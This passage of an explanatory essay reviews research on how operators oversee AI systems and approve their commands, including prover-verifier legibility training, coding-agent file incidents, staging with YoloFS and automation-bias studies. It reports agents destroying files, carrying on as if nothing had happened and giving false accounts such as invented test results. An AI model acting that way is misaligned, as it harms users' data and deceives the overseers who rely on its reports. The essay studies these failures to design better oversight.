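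To counter this, the researchers set up a game between the model, called the prover, and a much smaller model, the verifier, which judged its solutions. They rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and at other times for wrong ones that it accepted. In each round they trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against the improved verifier. Over the rounds, human judges became faster and more accurate at checking the solutions the prover wrote in its helpful role. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the untrained model's and more often correct, though less often correct than those of a model trained for correctness alone. This loss of accuracy is known as the *legibility tax*.

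Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. *Completeness* means that every solution from the helpful prover is correct and the checker accepts it. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects every wrong solution, even if the prover is trying to deceive it. No real checker meets either condition perfectly, but an approval screen needs both. With a perfectly legible screen, the control-room operator would approve all 198 sound commands and stop the two harmful ones. An operator who refused all 200 would have a catch rate of 100 per cent but leave the network unmanaged.

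Kirchner and colleagues also separate legibility from explainability. An explanation describes how a model reached its output, whether or not that output is correct, while a legible output lets the reader verify the result. The operator needs to know whether closing switch 31 is safe, but not how the AI system weighed its sensor readings.

Their experiment used problems with known answers, and the page gave judges everything they needed. But for a switching command, the decisive fact, the crew's permit, is in another database. Clear writing cannot make up for a fact that neither the model nor the operator has seen. More recent work has therefore turned to what the interface shows around the command. By 2026, researchers were testing whether people could find errors in the records of working agents, and whether software could show a command's effects without relying on the agent's description.

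### What belongs on the screen

The following table sets out six things an operator needs to see, with invented entries for switch 31.

| What to show | Entry for switch 31 |
|---|---|
| The effect | The neighbouring line will carry the suburb's extra load from 10:03 |
| What the command acts on | Switch 31, breaker 12 and the neighbouring line |
| Whether the operator can undo it | The switch can reopen in seconds, but an injury would be permanent |
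| The assumptions | Nobody is working on the neighbouring line |
| What the system looked for and did not find | Work permits: the system could not reach the permit database |
| Evidence independent of the AI's account | The permit database, opened beside the command: crew on the line until noon |

The fourth and fifth entries are easy to confuse. "No permits found" could mean that the system searched the database and found none, or that it never gained access. Only the first is evidence of safety, so the screen has to distinguish them.

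The last entry matters most, because the AI system may have supplied all the others. A system with no information about work permits may not list the assumption that none are in force. Asking it for its reasons does not solve this. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's explanation of its output does not accurately reflect the process that produced it, though he thinks such explanations can still be useful for prompting critical thought. If the interface can read the permit database reliably, the designer should go further and add a rule that blocks the command, leaving the operator to deal with permits that are ambiguous or out of date.

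Giving operators more information can also confuse them. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, dealt with equipment failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had both on-screen procedures and an AI system whose suggestions largely repeated them. Those who tried to follow both sometimes became confused, saw conflicts between the two and stopped using the AI. This suggests showing independent evidence as a few facts beside the command, with any disagreement marked, rather than as a second set of instructions.

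Participants who were unsure what their actions had done often concluded that the actions were not working, so they abandoned the recommended steps and tried other procedures, some of them wrong. An operator therefore needs to see a command's effect after execution as well as before it. One participant also shut down the whole plant while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Amazu and colleagues collected these observations during the trial and did not test them by comparing groups, but a designer can act on them with little effort.

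### When the prompt shows only the command

Programmers who use AI agents see many approval screens that lack most of these entries. A coding agent works partly through *shell commands*, typed instructions that run programs and can change any file the user can change. Before running one, the agent's software often shows the user its text and asks for approval.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking permission. Of the reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. In 31 of the 290, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user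 had allowed actions without a prompt, so a clearer prompt would not have helped.

Some of the uninformative prompts contained long, tangled commands, but short ones could be just as opaque. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in that script. The researchers also describe how a user might approve `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, without knowing that a malicious component will read the user's private login key. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell interprets that character as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

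The agent's own report was often unhelpful afterwards. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11 per cent. Data was permanently lost in 40 per cent of the cases where the researchers knew whether the user had recovered it.

These reports show that an operator can be present, read the prompt and consent without having been told what the command will do. They do not show how often agents cause harm, because people post about disasters and rarely about uneventful sessions, and nobody knows how many commands ran without trouble. The 31 reports also cannot be counted as 31 confirmed losses, since the 290 include attacks and weaknesses.

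### Rewriting a command as its effects

Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo. Codex proposes a script of several parts. It checks that the file exists, makes the change, then searches the file for both words. The part that changes something is:

`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

A programmer can decode this command, but someone who does not know `sed` can only guess what it does. `sed` edits text, `-i` makes it overwrite the file, `g` makes it replace every match on a line, and the two dots mean the folder above the current one. The following preview describes the same command by its effects. The file and the change come from the example, and the other entries are invented.

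```
CHANGES     1 file, outside the project folder
            /home/user/foo
            line 1:   hello  ->  replaced
CREATES     nothing
DELETES     nothing
UNDO        possible until you commit the change
ASSUMES     "hello" counts even inside a longer word
NOT FOUND   no backup of this file
SOURCE      comparison of the file before and after
```

With the preview, the operator can decide whether the change is the right one without having to work out what the command would do. The preview also shows that the file lies outside the project and that the command would alter words such as "hellos", both of which are easy to miss in the original command. Programmers should still be able to open the full command. The preview protects them only if the command it describes is the one that runs.

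One way to produce such a preview is a *dry run*, in which a program lists what it would do without doing it. Some everyday tools have this built in, including rsync, which copies files between computers. But a dry run relies on the program to report its own behaviour accurately, so it offers no protection against a malicious script or one whose author forgot to include a step in the dry run.

*Staging* avoids that dependence by letting the command run while holding back its changes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which does this for files. When a command alters a file, YoloFS writes the new version to separate storage and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own changes and can keep working. YoloFS records each change in a journal, which it later uses to list every file the session added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user then commits or discards the changes, and the agent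 cannot commit them. Because the user's real files change only at the commit, the user can intervene after seeing what the command did.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, one code-formatting script also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. Codex asked the user for permission each time, but the researchers did not count this as a success because its prompt showed only the command, not the hidden effect. With YoloFS, Claude Code received a list of file changes after each command, and it recognised and reversed the damage in 8 tasks.

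In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the changes. One script copied a program's source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude Code noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of releasing software. YoloFS still held the change for review, and the researchers classed all three cases as correctable by the user. But no users took part in this test, so it does not measure how many people would have spotted the deletion in the list.

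Staging also has limits that no display can remove. Discarding a session does not undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to a sensitive file, and the request names the file. YoloFS does not cover actions outside the file system, such as sending a message.

No one can stage the closing of a high-voltage switch either, so the control room would need a *simulation*, which predicts the effect from a model of the network. A good simulation could forecast the current on every line after switch 31 closes, but it would show nothing wrong, because a model of currents does not include people. A preview covers only the kinds of effect its designers thought to represent, which is another reason to put the permit beside it.

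### Three studies of people checking an agent

Microsoft researchers tested whether a complete record of an agent's work is a good way to let people check it. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. It displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience of agents.

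In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Participants noticed this three times, but none of them then reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. Both errors involve what the agent assumed or failed to find, which the six-part list above would put on the screen.

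For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions, a "citation" version linked statements in a written summary to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the citations and 65 per cent with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

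Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent visited the right website but doesn't show that it misread the price. Yet participants felt lost when a display left the process out, and they went back to the full record more often with the specification than with the other two displays.

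The third study put these lessons into one interface and compared it with a version of the original. The new display listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the relevant part of the record. It marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each participant used each interface to judge four finished answers, two right and two wrong.

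The researchers report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

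These estimates are rough because they come from 12 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in mistaken confidence barely excludes zero.

Participants judged answers slightly more accurately with the new interface, but they caught no more of the wrong ones. They made 48 judgements with each interface, 24 of them on wrong answers. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of those 24 wrong answers with each interface, a catch rate of about 54 per cent. The whole improvement in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the original interface. The new interface helped people find errors faster, but those who missed an error were more confident than with the original.

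The green ticks may explain part of this, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that they raised confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, so the display showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A checklist like this is easier to read than the agent's account but no more reliable. For a real check, something other than the agent would have to test each requirement, for instance by reading the price from the aquarium's website.

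Participants judged finished answers to questions, and approving a bad one had no consequences. They could also open a browser and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces. An operator with a minute to decide on a pending command can't do that, so the findings may understate how much a good display could help there. People prepared the displays by hand, so the findings also don't show how well automatically generated ones would work.

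### Do explanations reduce automation bias?

Many designers add a written rationale to each recommendation, expecting operators to spot bad reasoning. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not make people less likely to accept wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. If the task is already easy, or the explanation is as hard to follow as the task, people may as well trust the machine.

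Their experiments supported this. When the task was harder, people who saw explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when the bonus for good work was larger. The researchers concluded that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". Harvard's D^3 Institute likewise warns that people often avoid available explanations, and recommends giving people reasons to use them.

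In the invented control room, if the interface puts the permit record beside each command and cuts each check from 60 seconds to 20, checking the whole shift's commands takes about 67 minutes instead of 200. A paragraph on why moving the load is sensible makes each check longer, because the operator has to read it and still has to open the permit database.

Written rationales can increase deference to an AI's recommendations. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 228 reviewers, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals for a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. On criteria that called for personal judgement, reviewers followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale.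 The rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria.

That contrast fits the argument about the effort of checking. A reviewer can compare a factual claim with the proposal, but has no quick way to test a statement that an idea lacks promise, and may be persuaded by a fluent argument. Mouse-tracking data also fit this argument. Reviewers who engaged more deeply with a recommendation to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale to examine. This is only a correlation, and reviewers who already disagreed may have clicked more.

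*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment covering 3,002 decisions, found that rationales raised compliance but did not improve decision quality over bare recommendations. Both groups with AI did better than reviewers working alone. A newer version of the research, reported by Wright in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Reviewers given rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and they overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. The two versions disagree on whether AI advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but neither found any benefit from adding the rationale. The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard because nobody can yet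 know which proposals will succeed.

Expertise may protect people from wrong advice, though perhaps only where they can check the advice against something. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study of skin-disease diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Participants saw an AI prediction alone or with similar images, a heat map of important regions, or an explanation from a language model. People without medical training deferred most to the language model's explanations, right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The explanations also made them more confident in their wrong answers, as the new display did in the Magentic-UI study. Primary-care clinicians resisted wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. They already had a diagnosis in mind and could compare the AI's answer with the image and their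 own training. Experts were swayed as much as everyone else in the Harvard-led experiment, where much of the judgement was a matter of opinion.

The evidence favours short reasons that each point to something the operator can verify, and does not justify removing reasons from the screen altogether. For example, an operator can check "The neighbouring line has 30 per cent spare capacity" against a live meter reading shown beside it. The operator cannot check a reason such as "This is the safest way to protect the suburb", which may also make the command to close switch 31 harder to refuse.

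## Presenting a recommendation as one option and not as a decision

An operator who has the permit record on the screen may still approve closing switch 31, because the system has already proposed it and agreeing takes one click. Some designers therefore use a *non-final recommendation*, which leaves the decision open. The system may offer several options, show its advice only after the operator has reached a judgement, or criticise the operator's decision instead of proposing one.

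A recommendation can leave the choice open in its wording, as "Consider closing switch 31" does, or in its workflow. Whether the workflow leaves the choice open depends on what the operator has to do next. If accepting takes one click and any other remedy takes four minutes of building a switching plan by hand, the workflow favours acceptance however the recommendation is worded. A 60-second countdown to automatic execution favours it even more, because the operator can accept by doing nothing.

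Cautious wording alone has done little to prevent errors. When Skitka displayed the word "Verify" with every directive, her students made as many errors as before. Confident wording can do harm. In an experiment reported in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), when the system expressed more confidence in an automated diagnosis, people examined less information and were more likely to accept the diagnosis, even if it was wrong. In the control room, the system might calculate a 95 per cent probability that the line will overheat without having any data about the crew. If the screen shows "95 per cent" beside the command, the operator may take it as the probability that the command is safe.

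The following table shows five ways to keep the decision open, with invented entries for the overloaded line.

| Method | What the operator sees | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | "This line will overheat at 10:50. The neighbouring line has 30 per cent spare capacity." | The operator has to work out the action, and may think of the crew while doing so |
| Several options | Move the load, or ask the factory to reduce demand, with the cost and risk of each | The operator has to compare remedies |
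| Judgement first | The readings and a space for the operator's own choice, then the system's advice | The operator thinks before the advice can have any influence |
| Critiquing | The readings, then any objections to what the operator has chosen | The system checks a human plan and does not replace it |
| Evidence for and against | The facts that support each remedy and the facts that count against it | Contrary evidence is harder to overlook |

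### What an early suggestion does to a search

When storms block an aircraft's route, the pilot has to find another that balances safety, fuel and time. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested three versions of a planning program on 30 airline pilots, ten per version. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

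In the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and altitudes. In the constraints version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as each case began.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a route east, between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. One of the ten pilots using the sketching version chose that route, compared with three using the constraints version and four using the automatic one.

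Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Several found a better route to the west but rejected it because it crossed moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the computer's route, and they showed no sign of considering what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" is too shallow a label to guide a designer, because these pilots had generated and evaluated alternatives.

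The experimenters told the pilots that they could accept the automatically suggested route, keep the original or develop their own, and the tools for doing so were on the screen. But the suggested route was already complete before the pilots had started to think, and they fell back on it when another plan failed a test.

The first case shows how drawing a route themselves helped pilots consider the uncertainty in a forecast. The computer suggested passing close to the north side of a storm. Only two pilots in the sketching group took that route and six stayed further north, while nine of the ten pilots in each of the other two groups followed the suggestion. Drawing the route one leg at a time made the sketching group zoom in on the point where it turned towards the storm, and they then considered that the storm might move further than predicted. Both routes were reasonable, so the suggestion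 did no harm. Layton and colleagues had not predicted the difference, and they admitted that they had neglected the uncertainty in the forecast, just as the pilots with the automatic version had.

Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten in the sketching group went south around a storm into headwinds. That route took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel than going north. Three pilots in the group had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots whose program could suggest routes, 19 went north. In the third case, one pilot in the sketching group went around the entire storm to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

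In the fourth case, the program's design made little clear difference. The northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was moving that way, and a third of all the pilots thought the extra safety of a southern route was worth three more minutes. Layton and colleagues concluded that people should be able to build their own plans even when the computer offers some, because nobody could say objectively which route was right.

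With ten pilots per group, the difference between one and four poor choices could easily be due to chance. The study gives better evidence of how a suggestion influences people than of how often it misleads them, because the researchers recorded what the pilots looked at and said while planning.

### Several options, and the evidence for each

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer should find the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm, and leave the comparison to the pilot. They expected that having to choose would make pilots look at the weather data again. They did not test this, and they warned that people might fixate on the options shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that the computer had suggested a poor one.

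Whether a menu helps depends on how different its options are. Suppose the control-room system offers three ways to relieve the overloaded line, each using a different switch to send current into the neighbouring line. All three endanger the crew, so the operator has several options but no safe one. If the menu also includes asking the factory to reduce its demand, the operator has a safe option even without knowing about the permit. The difference may also prompt the operator to ask what is special about the neighbouring line.

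Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a related argument about much larger choices, such as a career. A person may have many options but little real choice if an AI system has already shaped which futures seem realistic or worth pursuing. A control-room system that selects the options has a similar power over what the operator considers, although Ji's focus is on life choices.

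Guerlain (2002), in *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies*, recommends letting people generate their own solutions alongside the automated ones and having the system compare them all. The operator could enter the factory's reduction as a fourth option and see its cost and the resulting load on every line beside the same figures for the system's proposals. The operator would then no longer have to weigh an idea without figures against a finished plan.

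Extra options take time to check. In the storm example, three options for each command would increase the checking time from 30 minutes to 90. A designer can reduce the work by offering alternatives only where the remedies differ in kind.

In the flight-planning experiment, pilots rejected the western route because of turbulence but did not examine the eastern route as critically. A display that shows the evidence for and against every option, organized by the same questions, makes that inconsistency visible. For the overloaded line, the questions might be how much load each remedy removes, whom it affects, how quickly the operator can reverse it and which safety records the system has checked. Moving the load would remove a lot of load, but the display would also show "work permits not checked".

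This display works best when someone other than the AI system chooses the questions, since the system may not list its own assumptions. The operator also has to decide how much each fact matters, and may find a long list of facts harder to use than a single recommendation. The flight-planning study suggests why such a display could help but did not compare one with an ordinary recommendation.

### Showing the situation instead of an order

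A *status display* shows the operator what is happening, while a *command display* shows what action to take. Of the four stages of automation, a status display automates the analysis and leaves the choice of action to the operator.

Aircraft icing is a demanding test of the two designs because wing and tail icing can require nearly opposite responses, and a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the problem worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave nine pilots a status display, nine a command display and nine neither. Each of the 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, for a total of 540. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

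Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

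The difference is probably because a status report gives the pilot a diagnosis to check. The pilot can compare "ice on the tail" with how the aircraft is behaving. An instruction to change the power or the flaps omits the diagnosis, so the pilot has to reconstruct it before noticing that the diagnosis is wrong. The comparison is harder when the icing is unfamiliar, because the pilot doesn't know what to expect.

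A status display can still mislead operators if its information is false. If the control-room screen lists the neighbouring line as "available", an operator who plans the switching personally will probably use it. Displaying "30 per cent spare capacity, permits not checked" is safer because it reports what the system measured and leaves the conclusion to the operator.

Operators also need the skill and the time to turn a description into an action. Bainbridge warned that unused skills fade, and someone who has approved finished commands for years may struggle to write one when the screen shows only the overload. When operators must respond within seconds, a command display may be the only usable format, and the designer then has to rely on limits set in advance. When they have a few minutes, the screen could show the status first and the command on request.

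### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Revealing advice only on request is one form of *cognitive forcing*, in which the interface makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Other forms require people to enter their own answer first or to wait before the advice appears. An operator who has already chosen a remedy can compare it with the system's proposal, and a disagreement suggests that either the operator or the system has missed something.

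*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these three forms in an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredient substitutions to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI system helped them but sometimes gave wrong advice. The researchers compared the forcing designs with two designs that showed the advice and an explanation straight away, and with a group that had no AI. People accepted wrong advice significantly less often with the forcing designs than with the two explanation designs.

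The participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so an organisation that chooses an interface by staff preference could reject the one that works best. Staff who must use a design they dislike may also look for ways around it, for example by entering an arbitrary answer to unlock the advice, which the system would still record as a judgement. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others.

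Judging first also takes time. If the control-room operator needs three minutes to work out a remedy without help, doing so for all 200 commands would take ten hours, which is longer than the eight-hour shift. The method is therefore practical only for a selected minority of commands, or for plans, which are far fewer.

### Letting the system criticise the operator's decision

In a *critiquing system*, such as a spelling checker, the person proposes a solution and the computer looks for problems in it. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, reviewed the method in a 2006 report. Such a system needs a model of expert performance, a model of the errors to look for, a way to detect them and a way to notify the user. It may report errors, point out omissions or suggest alternatives.

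Guerlain and colleagues tested this approach in blood banks in 1999. Before a transfusion, laboratory technologists have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could react with the donor's. They use a panel of test results to rule out candidates, and a mistake at any step can lead to the wrong conclusion. The researchers' program, AIDA, let technologists do this work themselves and alerted them when it detected an error. Technologists who received these alerts made fewer wrong identifications than a control group who did not.

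The method suits this task because the technologist already has to examine the evidence, and the program can compare each step with an established procedure. DRDC Valcartier also found that rule-based criticism works well where people follow well-defined procedures. It cited other researchers who thought critiquing was unpromising for complex fields such as medical diagnosis, where the knowledge needed to criticise a decision is hard to specify.

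The review distinguishes two kinds of critic. A *comparative* critic generates its own solution and reports how the user's differs from it. An *analytical* critic checks the user's solution against rules and known problems without producing its own. JANUS, a kitchen-design program, used an analytical critic that could flag a bad arrangement of units without being able to design a kitchen, although it could not find every possible fault.

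The choice between a comparative and an analytical critic could affect the repair crew's safety. Suppose the operator proposes asking the factory to reduce its demand, which is safe. A comparative critic without the permit data would work out its own solution, closing switch 31, and report that the operator's plan costs more, which would push the operator towards a dangerous plan. DRDC Valcartier warns that comparative critics can lead users to make their work more like the system's, and that they confuse people when several different solutions are valid. An analytical critic with the same data would find no broken rule in the factory plan and would not comment on it.

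However, that critic would also raise no objection if the operator proposed closing switch 31. An operator who takes the lack of an objection as approval commits an error of omission. The screen should therefore list what the critic did and did not check, for example "no objection to line loads, permits not checked", so that the operator does not mistake a partial check for a general clearance.

Critics can work under time pressure if they follow a plan as it develops. TraumaTIQ, a system described in the University of Pennsylvania technical report *Critiquing* (1996), evaluated the physician's proposed plan during the emergency treatment of injured patients so that it could intervene before problems occurred. Guerlain also suggests letting operators set their own temporary alerts. The control-room operator could ask for a warning if anyone registers a permit on the neighbouring line before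 noon, which would cover a crew that starts work after the operator has checked.

With a critic, the operator still writes every plan, so the organisation loses much of the speed it wanted from automation. A critic makes most sense where people already do the work competently but an occasional mistake has serious consequences. Where an AI system has taken over that work and proposes 200 commands per shift, a critic could help at most with the few commands the operator writes personally.

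### Why judging first did not help with heart sounds

A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 casts doubt on how well cognitive forcing works. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve its accuracy. In the last block, that group was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

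The AI was always wrong in that block, so physicians answered correctly only when they rejected its advice, and the two figures measure how often they did. The group that judged first failed to correct the AI in 48 per cent of cases, and the other group in 35 per cent. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites an earlier study of mammograms with similar failure rates, in which experienced physicians did not overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. The tasks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that judging first lowered the failure rate.

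The study was small and tested a single skill in a laboratory. Thirty-eight per cent of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most real systems do. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw, which added a source of confusion besides the AI's wrong answers. The 13-point gap is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, though it is a better reason not to assume that the method helps.

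One possible reason for the difference from the 2021 experiment is that the physicians could not reliably work out the right answer on their own. Let *q* be the probability that an operator's first judgement is right when the system is wrong, and *k* the probability that the operator keeps that judgement after seeing the system's answer. Ignoring operators who start out wrong and then correct themselves, the share of the system's errors that operators catch is *q* × *k*. This is 72 per cent if *q* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.8, but 36 per cent if both are 0.6. Both values are likely to be low for a physician who is unsure what a faint sound means.

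In the control room, *q* may be close to zero. An operator who judges first, using the same screen as the AI system, sees an overloaded line and a neighbour with spare capacity, and will probably choose to move the load. When the system then proposes closing switch 31, it appears to confirm the operator's judgement, although both have missed the same permit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, reports that physicians may likewise accept wrong advice that fits their existing hypothesis, and that they frequently dismiss correct advice in favour of their first impressions. Committing to a judgement early could strengthen both tendencies.

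This explanation fits the skin-disease study, where primary-care clinicians could check the AI's prediction against the image and resisted wrong advice without any forcing. The technologists in the blood-bank study had test results and a procedure for interpreting them. To test the explanation directly, researchers would need to compare each physician's first and final answers in the heart-sound study, which would separate physicians who started out wrong from those who abandoned a correct answer.

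Time pressure probably explains less, since the pilots in the flight-planning experiment had roughly an hour and a half for four cases, and four of the ten with automatic suggestions still chose the dangerous route. Time matters more for the choice of method, because a pilot dealing with ice on an approach can read a status display but cannot write down a diagnosis and wait for a second opinion.

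How often the system is wrong also affects whether judging first is worthwhile, because the method can make people reject good advice as well as bad. Suppose that judging first raises the control room's catch rate from 50 to 75 per cent, but also raises the share of sound commands the operator refuses from 1 to 5 per cent. The following table shows the average effect on a shift of 200 commands.

| Harmful commands in the shift | Extra harmful commands stopped | Extra sound commands refused |
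|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | about 8 |
| 60 | 15 | about 6 |

When two commands are harmful, judging first leads the operator to refuse about 16 more sound commands for each extra harmful one stopped. It is then worthwhile only if executing a harmful command does more than 16 times as much harm as refusing a sound one, even before counting the operator's time. That may well be true of switching near a repair crew, but not of setting a cooling fan. When 60 commands are harmful, the extra catches outnumber the extra refusals. A system with that error rate should not be proposing commands at all, but experiments often use similar rates to produce enough errors to measure. A forcing design that improves overall accuracy in such an experiment may reduce it in a system that is right 99 per cent of the time.

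In the heart-sound study, the researchers also made the AI less accurate without telling the participants, who had begun with one that was right nine times out of ten. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5 per cent did so when asked directly. Neely reports that the researchers favour controls at the level of the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions that no single reviewer sees. Operators' first judgements could supply some of the data for this. If operators and the system usually agree on nine commands out of ten, and one week they agree on only six, a supervisor has a reason to investigate even if no individual operator has noticed a change. The supervisor would have to check both the system and the operators, because agreement would also fall if operators had become careless about their first answers.

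## Letting operators change a command before it runs

An operator who finds out about the repair crew may still agree that the overloaded line needs relief. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the operator has to either endanger the crew or leave the line to overheat, even though changing one switch number might avoid both. An interface that allows such a change has to work out what else it affects before running the command. Its designer also has to consider whether operators' changes will be improvements, because in several studies many were not.

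### Six possible responses

The following table sets out what an operator could do with the plan to close switch 31 and then open breaker 12.

| Response | Example | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Let switch 31 close | That the command is safe as it stands |
| Reject | Keep switch 31 open | That the command is harmful |
| Edit a parameter | Close switch 47, which leads to a third line | Which switch is safe, and what else depends on it |
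| Edit the plan | Ask the factory to reduce demand first, and move load only if that is not enough | How the steps fit together |
| Add a constraint | Keep the neighbouring line out of all switching until noon, and ask for a new proposal | That a crew is on the line |
| Take over | Operate the switches by hand | How to do the whole job |

Adding a constraint takes the least work for an operator who has spotted a problem. The operator supplies the missing fact, and the system redoes the electrical calculations. The constraint also applies to every later command that involves the line, whereas editing a switch number protects the crew only during that command. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the agent interface of that name, gives the everyday example of a user who asks for a laptop charger. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows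 that only the manufacturer's website officially sells it and can tell the agent so before it starts.

Magentic-UI lets users edit the agent's plan, but when the agent stops before a risky action, they can only approve or disapprove the action. Four of the 12 people in a user study asked for a third option that would let them redirect the agent.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an interface that let users change an AI agent's action before it ran. At each step, users could let the agent proceed, give it written feedback, or specify the action themselves by choosing it from a list and filling in the details. The 124 people with these controls specified 445 actions and gave feedback 254 times. After feedback, the agent proposed a new action for the user to check, but it carried out a user's own action directly. That is convenient, but an operator who typed 13 instead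 of 31 would not be asked to check the action before it ran.

When an operator takes over and then hands control back, the system needs to know what the operator changed. Magentic-UI reminds users who take over the browser to tell the agent what they changed. In a control room, the system should check the position of every switch before it resumes, because an operator who has just dealt with an emergency may forget to report one.

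### What the system must do after an edit

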